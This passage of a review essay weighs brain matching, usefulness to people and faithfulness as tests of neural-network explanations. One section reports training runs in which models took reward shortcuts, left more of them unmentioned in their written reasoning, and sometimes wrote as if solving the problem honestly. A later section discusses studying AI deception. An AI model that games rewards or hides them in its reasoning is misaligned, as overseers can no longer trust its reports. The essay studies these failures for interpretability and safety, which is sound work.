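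The team removed the first and last minute of each scan and ran a new search, which reached a score of 0.0851, compared with 0.0826 for GPT2-XL. This is weak evidence that the readable model is as good as GPT2-XL, because the agent had spent almost 4,000 rounds improving the model's score on the same stories. In the first search, the last model before the jump reached 85 percent of GPT2-XL's score on the stories used in the search but only 70 percent on ten new ones.

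The agent also wrote a model for recordings made from electrodes on a patient's brain while sounds played. It scored 0.074, compared with 0.082 for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper also did better in all five other patients tested.

### Sparse autoencoders in the visual cortex

The accuracy a readable model loses may depend on how short the explanation has to be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the shortest possible explanation, one feature per voxel. They trained sparse autoencoders on six image networks and matched each voxel in the visual cortex with the feature whose activity was most similar across thousands of photographs.

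Single features had an average similarity of 0.243, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is about 72 percent of the 0.337 reached by a trained encoding model. In regions known to respond to faces, bodies, scenes, words or food, the best-matching features responded to the same things. Lepori and colleagues used 18 features per voxel and lost almost no accuracy relative to their own baseline, but the two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell how much the extra features helped.

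In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) instead trained sparse autoencoders on the brain recordings themselves to break each visual region's activity into patterns. They then found the photographs that evoked each pattern most strongly, and AI models chose a description that fit those photographs, such as "open mouth" or a particular sport.

Of about 1,300 candidate descriptions, an average of 104 per person fit at least one autoencoder pattern well, compared with 42 for single voxels and 20 or fewer for each of three older methods. The team then added about 120,000 responses that another model had predicted for photographs nobody had seen in the scanner. The autoencoders' total rose to 219, but one of the older methods reached 207. These totals are less secure because each description's score averages results from measured and predicted responses, so some of the increase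 may come from regularities in the predicting model rather than in the brain.

This study counts how many patterns people could describe in words. It does not measure how accurately those descriptions predict responses to new photographs, so it can't show whether readability reduces accuracy.

### Where the cost remains, and who judged readability

For fMRI responses to language, readable models often lose only a few percent in accuracy. In early visual cortex, the agents' model matched AlexNet. The gap is larger in ventral visual cortex, and the 35 questions predicted electrode recordings poorly. Even the small gaps may understate the loss, because many of the opaque models were old or restricted. AlexNet dates from 2012 and GPT2-XL from 2019, and several comparisons gave language models only about ten words of context.

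The evidence that these models are readable is weaker than the evidence about their accuracy.

| Work | What a person would read | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Benara and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions | No readers; the questions are in plain language |
| Kolling and colleagues | Ratings of 65 named properties | 921 people, who rated words but did not use the brain model |
| Lepori and colleagues | Names of sparse features | The authors |
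| Mehta and colleagues | Code and a short description | Language models and the authors |
| Mao and colleagues | Photographs that activate a feature | The authors |
| Wasserman and colleagues | Descriptions of brain patterns | AI models that label images |

None of these teams reports testing whether someone who has read the model can predict how a voxel will respond to a new sentence or photograph. That would be the most direct test of whether a model is explicable to users.

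Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, use an opaque model to predict brain responses and derive from it a short explanation of what a voxel or region responds to. A language model then writes new text to fit the explanation, and the researchers check in new brain scans whether the text produces the expected response. The explanations succeeded for both single voxels and whole regions. They were more accurate when the underlying model predicted brain responses better and more consistently, so an accurate opaque model can help researchers find a good readable explanation.

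## Does passing either test show that an explanation is true?

An explanation can match the brain and help people predict a network's output while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a network learns to tell beagles from cats using photographs in which nearly all the beagles are on grass and nearly all the cats are indoors. It learns to rely entirely on the grass. Someone who doesn't know this explains that the network labels an animal "beagle" when it has floppy ears.

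Most people would find the ear explanation clear, and it predicts the network's labels well on ordinary photographs. If 100 such photographs show 48 beagles on grass, 2 beagles indoors, 47 cats indoors and 3 cats on grass, a person who follows the explanation correctly predicts the network's label for 95 of them. The ear explanation might also match brain recordings better than the correct explanation does, since human viewers attend to the animal.

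To expose the mistake, a researcher can cut the beagle out of a photograph and paste it onto a picture of a sofa.

| Photograph | Label expected from the ear explanation | Network's label |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle on grass | Beagle | Beagle |
| Cat on a sofa | Cat | Cat |
| Same beagle, moved to a sofa | Beagle | Cat |
| Same cat, moved to grass | Cat | Beagle |

The beagle has the same ears in both of its photographs, so they can't be the reason the label changed. The researcher should also paste the beagle onto a different lawn. If the network still labels it "beagle", the pasting itself did not cause the change.

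### Changing the part that an explanation names

Researchers test faithfulness inside a network in much the same way. They pick a component named in the explanation, predict how changing it should affect the output, and then change it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) mention three ways to do this. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its activity to zero. Patching replaces its activity with activity recorded on another input. Steering pushes the activity in a chosen direction.

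These tests separate what a network contains from what it uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network perform worse. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent an input by patching the information in.

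A layer of the beagle classifier might well carry information about floppy ears, which a researcher could detect by training a small classifier on the layer's activity. But removing that information would leave every label unchanged, so the network doesn't use it. Information about grass meets all three conditions. Patching the grass activity from a photograph of a lawn into the network's run on a photograph of a cat on a sofa would change the label to "beagle".

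An encoding model tests only whether the network's activity contains information that predicts brain activity. If the unused ear activity helps predict a voxel, it raises the brain score as much as it would if the network relied on it.

A single removal can mislead researchers when a network has a backup. Suppose components A and B both detect grass, and either one is enough. If a researcher proposes that A does the job alone and removes everything except A, the network still works, which seems to confirm the proposal. But the network also still works if the researcher removes only A, because B still detects grass.

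Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a stricter test for circuits, which are sets of components that supposedly carry out a task together. Let M be the whole network, C the proposed circuit, and F a measure of performance. The circuit is complete if, for every set K of its components,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

Let F be 1 if the network works and 0 if it doesn't. For the circuit that contains only A, removing A gives |0 − 1| = 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B makes it complete. A circuit should also be minimal, meaning that each component makes a difference in at least one situation. B meets this criterion because the circuit needs it when A is removed, whereas a component unrelated to grass would never make a difference. The criteria are in tension, and sometimes no circuit can satisfy them all.

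Changing the input can't expose every mistake in an explanation. For example, a network could add single digits by storing all 100 answers. If a researcher explained it as counting up from the first digit, the explanation would predict every output correctly and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such an explanation behaviorally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because explanatory faithfulness requires its steps to closely match the network's activity at each layer. For 3 + 4, a researcher could look inside the network for the intermediate totals 4, 5 and 6, which counting requires but retrieving a stored answer doesn't.

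### Readable reasoning that leaves out the cause

The reasoning a language model writes before answering is about as readable as an explanation can be. In October 2026, Google described a training run that made such reasoning less truthful. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

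The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

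If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, though it used the related terms much less often, so the 61 percent drop doesn't mean that it hid 61 percent of them.

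In a similar run, Google computed the penalty without the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to other training. Even so, someone who assumed the model had worked honestly whenever it didn't mention a shortcut would have been wrong more often at the end of training than at the start.

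Written reasoning can also be false. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to take shortcuts. When training included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior, the model took shortcuts while writing as if it were solving the problem. This may be because the penalty kept its wording close to the original model's.

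Readers can't rely on their confidence to catch such cases, since people were most confident about the features of the vision model DINOv2, even though these were among the least readable.

### Autoencoders that behave alike but find different features

A sparse autoencoder can produce a list of features that people can name, but a second autoencoder may produce a different list. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activity from three language models. The reference autoencoders were trained on activity from 500 million tokens and the others on activity from 5, 25 or 50 million, all for the same number of steps.

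The autoencoders performed similarly by many measures. When the team replaced a model's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's next-word predictions worsened by about the same amount whether the autoencoder was trained on 25 million, 50 million or 500 million tokens. The difference was modest even with 5 million. Single features also detected named concepts about as well as in the reference.

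Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether the features themselves were the same. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it in the layer's activity, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the rebuilt activity. The team paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. Each time, they chose the pairing with the greatest total cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two features counted as counterparts if both pairings matched them. For a strict match, both similarities also had to exceed 0.7.

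The table shows the results for two autoencoder designs trained on Google's Gemma 2, as percentages of features.

| Training data | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: strict match | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 76.2 | 28.4 | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 | 83.5 | 28.9 |

A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the strict standard is not very demanding. The looser standard allows pairs of features that a person would describe differently. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the small autoencoder responded to medical words, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

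Training autoencoders on more data steadily improved their match with the reference but did not consistently make their features easier to describe. In several settings, the autoencoders trained on less data scored higher on an automated test of descriptions. So even a feature with a good description may not appear in another autoencoder.

A shortage of data only partly explains the low percentages. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. Comparing two autoencoders, each trained on 500 million tokens, would show how high the percentages in the table could realistically go.

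The instability may also matter less than it seems. According to another study they cite, by Gerasimov and colleagues, the unstable features contribute little to rebuilding the activity, and they cluster in small groups of dimensions that do recur. The autoencoders may recover the same group but use different axes within it. If so, a claim about the whole group would be safer than a claim about one feature.

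Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should expect a single correct list. Biologists describe an organism in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only true description. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead hold that each network has one ideal explanation, given by its internal computations, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent they match it.

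The two views disagree more about whole lists of features than about particular claims. Even if several lists are acceptable, a claim that removing one feature will stop a model from discussing cancer is either right or wrong, and researchers can test it. Finding the same feature again doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because a method with a consistent bias would repeat its mistakes.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

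Neuroscientists have long studied brains by removing parts of them, recording what single neurons respond to and looking for patterns across many neurons. Their conclusions are hard to check because nobody fully understands how a brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors to start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

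A good explanation of the processor would describe how it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead them toward that description.

They first disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing its input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one.

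Some of the 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need at that point and the other games did not. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that they were "Donkey Kong transistors". That name would be false even though the result of the intervention was correct.

The same caution applies to artificial networks. Removing a component shows that the network needs it for the inputs tested, but it doesn't show what the component does. The result also depends on how researchers disable the component, because a transistor stuck on can disrupt a circuit differently from a missing one.

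Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, as a neuron in the visual system might. Jonas and Kording show five such transistors with strong preferences, none of which was directly involved in setting the brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms that looked much like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. A system can therefore share some statistics with a brain without working like one. Jonas and Kording did not fit an encoding model, so their results don't show that a processor would get a high brain score.

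Some of the methods' findings were correct. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method for finding shared patterns across all the transistors detected the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real, but they reveal little about how the processor computes.

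Results from a processor may not apply to brains, because a small team designed the processor, its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons do, and it performs far fewer operations in parallel. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be cautious about generalizing. But they reply that brains also have modules and rhythms, and they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

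That reply may not hold for some of the methods. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, but most animals can lose a neuron without obvious harm. A method that fails on such a fragile device might do better on a brain, though the brain's backups would create other problems.

Another objection is that starting a video game involves many operations at once, whereas a careful neuroscientist would choose a task that isolates one. Jonas and Kording accept that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the processor had been repeating a single operation, but they answer that isolating one function in a brain is extremely difficult or impossible. They also concede that they used the methods naively and that newer methods might do better.

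These objections limit what we can conclude about neuroscience from the study, but one well-understood counterexample is enough to show that the methods don't guarantee a true explanation.

### Choosing between explanations that survive

Interventions can rule out explanations, but more than one may remain. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two teams studied the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

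Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a way to choose. First, an explanation must be valid. It must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace an unbroken chain of causes and make predictions that could turn out false. Researchers should then compare valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The account lists more than a dozen, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and treats three as the most important:

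- **Simplicity**, which they measure in several ways, such as by the length of the explanation.
- **Fruitfulness**, meaning success on data that nobody had when devising the explanation.
- **Being hard to vary**, meaning that no small edit would improve the explanation.

They define the last of these with a score,

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score.

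Suppose the data in the beagle example include the pasted photographs. The ear explanation fails for beagles on sofas. Adding "unless the dog is indoors" might lose 5 points for complexity but gain 30 for fit, which would raise the score by 25, so the ear explanation is easy to vary. The grass explanation already fits, and an exception would only make it longer. But on ordinary photographs alone, the two explanations would score much closer together. The virtues help most when someone has already collected data for which the explanations make different predictions.

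Current methods fall short on different explanatory virtues. Explanations from sparse autoencoders are easy to vary because researchers can enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason. Circuits give better causal explanations, but researchers usually study them one at a time, so the explanations seldom connect different behaviors.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think more highly of compact proofs. In this method, a program uses the explanation to prove that a network's accuracy cannot fall below some level. Checking every possible input would give the tightest guarantee but would take a lot of computation and require no understanding of the network. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with nearly as tight a guarantee. Gross and colleagues, who developed the method, found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees and shorter proofs. Nobody yet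 knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

The weakest part of the account is the claim that simplicity points to the truth. Training rewards a network for good outputs, whether or not it produces them simply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. For such a network, the simplest explanation that fits the available data may be simpler than what the network does. In their other paper, they state the assumption as the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize to new data. They say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it.

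### A faithful explanation that nobody can follow

A complete list of a network's weights, with the rules for combining them, is perfectly faithful to the network, but engineers who have one still ask for explanations. One can therefore object that a faithful description doesn't explain anything if nobody can follow it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely accept this. They regard explanations as compressed descriptions that help someone understand, and note that a compressed computer file is usually no easier to understand than the original. In their view, the best explanation depends on the concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do. Someone who only wants to steer a model may need less precision than someone who must guarantee its safety.

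The objection shows that a good explanation needs more than faithfulness, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unnecessary. The ear explanation is false however many people understand it. Readers can reasonably accept some loss of detail. "It relies on grass" leaves out which shades of green the network detects, but still gives the right prediction for all 100 photographs and for the pasted ones. Researchers need to test usefulness separately, because a common faithfulness metric did not predict which heat maps helped people.

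The table compares several explanations on all three tests. The first three are hypothetical.

| Explanation | Brain match | Usefulness to people | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Floppy ears", for the beagle classifier | Probably passes | Passes on ordinary photographs, fails on pasted ones | Fails |
| "Grass", for the same classifier | Probably fails | Passes | Passes |
| Complete list of a network's weights | Passes only if the network does | Fails | Passes |
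| Conductance of GPT-2's last layer | Passes, because it counts words | Not tested | Passes |
| Grad-CAM maps for the husky-or-wolf classifier | Not tested | Passes | Deletion metric only |
| Written reasoning that omits a shortcut | Not tested | Not tested | Fails |

All the real cases have gaps, because none of the teams ran all three tests on the same explanation.

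## Which standard suits which purpose?

People want explanations of neural networks for different reasons. A neuroscientist may want to use a network to explain the brain, a hospital may want to check a system before relying on it, and a chess player may want to learn from a program that plays better than any person. A match with the brain matters most to the neuroscientist and is usually irrelevant to the hospital and the chess player.

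### Explaining the brain

A network can predict how a brain area will respond without explaining why it responds that way. Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about what else a model needs to explain the response, and about whether people have to understand the model.

Kaplan and Craver proposed the best-known requirement, model-to-mechanism mapping (3M), in 2011. As Cao and Yamins report in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), 3M requires that the variables in the model correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organization of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

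For ResNet-50 to explain how monkeys recognize objects under 3M, its layers must correspond to real stages of the visual system, and the effect of one layer on the next must correspond to the effect of one stage on the next. A high brain score doesn't establish either correspondence, because ridge regression can use any weighted mixture of units that predicts the recordings.

3M doesn't require anyone to understand the model. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues) cites later work by Craver and Kaplan for the view that a model can explain something even if people barely understand the model. Craver also warns, in a passage quoted in Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, that the pleasure of understanding often feels just like the pleasure of misunderstanding.

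Critics have argued that computational models fit 3M poorly. Cao and Yamins defend deep networks with a version that allows more abstraction, called 3M++. This version requires a model to be "runnable", meaning it can reproduce the phenomenon. If a network recognizes objects without simulating the chemistry of neurons, that chemistry isn't needed to explain how recognition is possible at this level of description. 3M++ also requires researchers to map the model onto a brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain onto another's. Two monkeys don't have matching sets of neurons, so neuroscientists already compare their brains through a mathematical transformation.

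Cao and Yamins point out that neuroscientists already describe a neuron in the visual system as adding up weighted inputs and applying a simple function to the sum. A unit in ResNet-50 uses the same formula. If the formula is too simple, much of experimental neuroscience has the same problem. Cao and Yamins conclude that some deep networks are reasonably good mechanistic models of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) extends the discussion to language models and to what one would need in order to show how people actually process language, not just how they might.

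The weak point of 3M++ is the choice of transformation. With ridge regression, very different vision models get equally high scores, though they can't all work the way the visual cortex does. Höfling and colleagues therefore want separate criteria for models of how the brain computes and for tools that predict brain activity, for which ordinary brain scores may be enough.

Colaço and colleagues describe a more demanding test by Sexton and Love (2022), who mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's layers and checked whether the network could still categorize objects. It could do so only when the activity was mapped onto a late layer, even when the activity came from early visual areas. This is evidence against the common claim that a network's successive layers correspond to successive areas of the brain.

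Unlike Kaplan and Craver, Cao and Yamins require an explanatory model to be intelligible, but in the second part of their work they define intelligibility as grasping what a system's behavior depends on. A neuroscientist could understand why IT neurons respond as they do by knowing that the visual system had to solve object recognition under certain constraints, even if nobody could name any of the model's units. They support this with the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. If so, a network and a brain that both solve a hard task should resemble each other. This kind of understanding might satisfy a neuroscientist, but it wouldn't help a user predict which label ResNet-50 will give a photograph.

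Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists often have to choose between accurate prediction and understanding. The argument uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its typical consequences without exact calculation. For example, if an older model of a visual neuron adds up the light falling on one part of the image, scientists can see that more light there will produce a stronger response. Deep networks predict the responses of neurons in the primary visual cortex more accurately, but they don't let scientists anticipate those responses in this way.

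Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off is permanent in such cases. Neurons' responses to natural scenes depend on many properties of the image in complicated ways. An accurate model has to capture these dependencies, which makes it too complicated to reason about informally. The full equation that a trained network computes would have far more terms than the older models, and scientists could not easily sketch it as a circuit, as they can with many of those models.

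On this account, a model can explain without giving understanding, or the reverse. The networks Chirimuuta discusses fail 3M because nobody intended their units to stand for parts of the brain. Scientists can still use them to answer some what-if questions, such as how a neuron would have responded to a different picture, which meets one common standard for explanation. Conversely, the older models, though inaccurate, help scientists understand neurons. Chirimuuta takes this as a reason to think that understanding doesn't always require literally true descriptions.

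In newer studies, readable models of fMRI responses to language often lose only a few percent in accuracy, which suggests that readability can require giving up less accuracy than Chirimuuta implies. But Chirimuuta's examples come mostly from electrode recordings, where the loss may be larger. Also, the vision model that AI agents wrote as code has 9,996 outputs, so it probably doesn't meet de Regt's criterion.

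Some models in neuroscience have both matched the brain well and been easy for people to use. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who captured a neuron's electrical spike with four variables and a handful of parameters. It contrasts their model with a transformer trained on simulated orbits, which could predict the movements of planets but did not uncover the laws behind them.

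Thompson treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question with a stated scope. If someone asks why one unit in ResNet-50 responds to faces, an answer could describe the unit's inputs and weights or how training produced them. A good answer to why face-selective cells or units appear in both brains and networks would leave out most of the details of each and keep only what they have in common. So two people can disagree about whether a network explains face recognition just because they have different questions in mind. Thompson also warns against confusing explanation with "explained variance", which only measures how well one set of numbers predicts another.

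Thompson thinks an explanation can be true even if people can't understand it, as with a true explanation sent by aliens that nobody on Earth could follow. Thompson does want intelligible explanations, because an explanation that nobody ever understands can't have any impact. But Thompson treats intelligibility as a secondary constraint, and thinks scientists who insist on it too early may miss complicated truths.

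Whichever of these accounts is right, a model of the brain must be tested against evidence about the brain, so neuroscientists need some form of brain correspondence. They disagree about whether the model must also be explicable, but if so, it would need to be explicable to experts. Making the network readable might not be enough to achieve this. Colaço and colleagues distinguish between understanding a model and understanding how it maps onto the brain. A person could know what every unit in a layer responds to and still learn little from a regression that maps the layer onto the brain using 2,048 weights for each voxel.

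### Checking a deployed AI system

Someone deciding whether to rely on an X-ray classifier needs to know when it will be wrong. An explanation is good for this purpose if it helps them predict the classifier's mistakes or notice that it relies on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the image. Brain recordings don't provide that information.

Demanding a match with the brain could do harm. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre suggest that strategies unlike those of human vision may be very valuable for analyzing medical images. A hospital that insisted on a brain-like classifier might reject a better one, or end up with one that misses the same tumors as its radiologists.

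The case for explicability to users needs qualifying, because users don't always want the truth from an explanation. Thompson notes that people may want a justification, as when a judge has to defend a sentence, and cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner's observation that people often don't prefer the most causally accurate account. A correct scientific explanation may also be useless to someone without the background to follow it. Anyone who tests an explanation on users should therefore also check that it is faithful to the network.

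Neuroscience can still help with this work, because researchers can borrow its methods without requiring a network to resemble a brain. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for analyzing a system that processes information. They illustrate the framework with a cash register.

| Level | What it asks | For a cash register |
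|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds prices |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits |

He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers would define lying for an AI system and find out which inputs and internal states lead to it. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive. At the implementation level, they would look for the units or layers involved. He and colleagues think most interpretability research has focused on implementation and neglected the computational level.

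The neglect can matter in practice. Suppose a team finds units that become active whenever a language model says something false. The team can't tell whether the units detect deception or just error unless it has decided how lying differs from making a mistake. It could settle this without brain data by testing the model on questions it gets wrong by accident.

Methods borrowed from neuroscience need checking, though. When Jonas and Kording tried some on a microprocessor, they found transistors that seemed to be devoted to a single video game but weren't.

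Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, describe eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer and group them by aim. Robustness means responding safely to unexpected inputs, specification means doing what people intend, and assurance means being able to check that a system works as intended. Some proposals instead aim to simulate the human mind, including whatever makes it safe.

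| Proposal | What it takes from neuroscience or cognitive science | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Methods | Assurance |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Models of human thinking | Simulation, assurance |
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Models of the senses | Robustness |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Recordings | Specification, robustness |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | The goals that guide the brain's learning | Specification |
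| Build an evolutionary curriculum | The course of evolution | Specification |
| Build embodied digital twins | Brain activity and behavior | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | The brain's wiring and activity | Simulation |

Checking a deployed system falls under assurance, which only two of the eight proposals list as an aim. Only the proposal to use neuroscience methods for interpretability applies directly to existing systems, and it doesn't require them to match a brain. Most of the others are ideas for building safer AI by copying something from brains, and a system built that way would still need checking.

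A general resemblance to the human brain wouldn't show that a system is safe, either. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, have systematic biases and often fail to cooperate. They propose copying only selected properties, such as the robustness of human perception. An average brain score can't show whether a network has the desirable properties without the others.

So far, training on brain data has changed vision models only slightly. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, trained a small vision transformer alternately on brain recordings and ImageNet. Its average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 percent. Brain scores also rose and accuracy fell for the four other models they tested. They didn't measure safety. If the training made a model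 more robust, the slight loss of accuracy might be worth accepting.

There is some evidence that learning from people can do this. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that networks trained to rely on the same parts of images as people became more human-like in their sensitivity to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network. The training used people's judgments and no brain recordings.

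### Learning from systems that exceed people

If a network has learned something that no person knows, people can't test an explanation of that knowledge by how well it matches a human brain. As networks improve, their scores for matching the brain also stop rising in step with their ability.

For years, image classifiers that were more accurate also predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better, so neuroscientists hoped that progress in AI would bring better models of the brain. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that the trend had reversed (*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*). The experimenters had shown the monkeys each picture many times in different positions to map how strongly the neurons responded to each part of it.

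More accurate networks tended to predict these maps less well. A network with 74.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet predicted them as well as one with 84.9 percent. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. The data were limited because each monkey saw only 14 pictures and the 95 recorded neurons came from regions chosen for their response to faces. But Linsley and colleagues found the same trade-off in three public datasets from Brain-Score.

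In their later paper, Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best models explained about half of the variance in the IT recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at labeling images, matched IT no better than a 2019 network.

Linsley and colleagues also showed that the decline can be reversed. In about 200,000 images, people had marked the parts they found important for recognizing the objects. The team trained six networks to label images and penalized them for relying on different parts than people did. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the 135 others. The decline therefore seems to come from how researchers train accurate networks, not from a basic mismatch between the networks and brains.

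The most extensive study since then found that brain scores level off but did not find a general decline. Gokce and colleagues used more than 600 vision models and eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They described the effect of training with curves such as

S = E − A·X^(−α)

where S is the brain score, X is the amount of training data, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. As X grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and S approaches a ceiling, E. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would halve the remaining distance to the ceiling. Each further tenfold increase would halve it again, so the gains would become ever smaller.

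Scores approached a ceiling for every type of recording, and many different designs scored about the same. Among models trained on labeled images, the more accurate ones still had higher average scores, though the differences were small among the top models. Averaging over many brain regions and datasets could hide a decline in IT. The 2023 study used few pictures, which could make a decline look larger than it is. The leveling off is well supported, but whether scores also fall seems to depend on the recordings and on which models researchers compare.

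The amount of data used to fit the regression mattered more than any other factor that Gokce and colleagues studied. A brain score therefore partly reflects how many recordings the researchers had.

More capable language models do not always have higher brain scores either. *From Language to Cognition* found that brain scores were more closely linked to knowledge of linguistic rules than to reasoning. It also found that models with better next-word prediction had higher brain scores, but this correlation faded once the models surpassed human proficiency in language. Larger models did not reliably have higher brain scores once the team controlled for the number of features available to the regression.

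Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews a study in which scores rose with the logarithm of model size. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found no systematic increase in scores between about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

*From Language to Cognition* uses recordings from the brain's language network and concludes that this network mainly represents linguistic structure. A model could therefore reason in ways that resemble other parts of the brain without its score for matching these recordings showing it. The score is least informative about the abilities that have improved most, which are the ones people might hope to learn from.

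Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn from a stronger system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and taught them to four of the world's leading grandmasters.

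When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores several possible continuations. To find candidate concepts, the researchers first looked for directions in its internal activity that distinguished the continuation it preferred from worse ones, favoring directions that involved few units.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways. To check that a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and tested whether this version then chose better moves in new positions involving the same concept. To check that a concept was new to people, they tested whether it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

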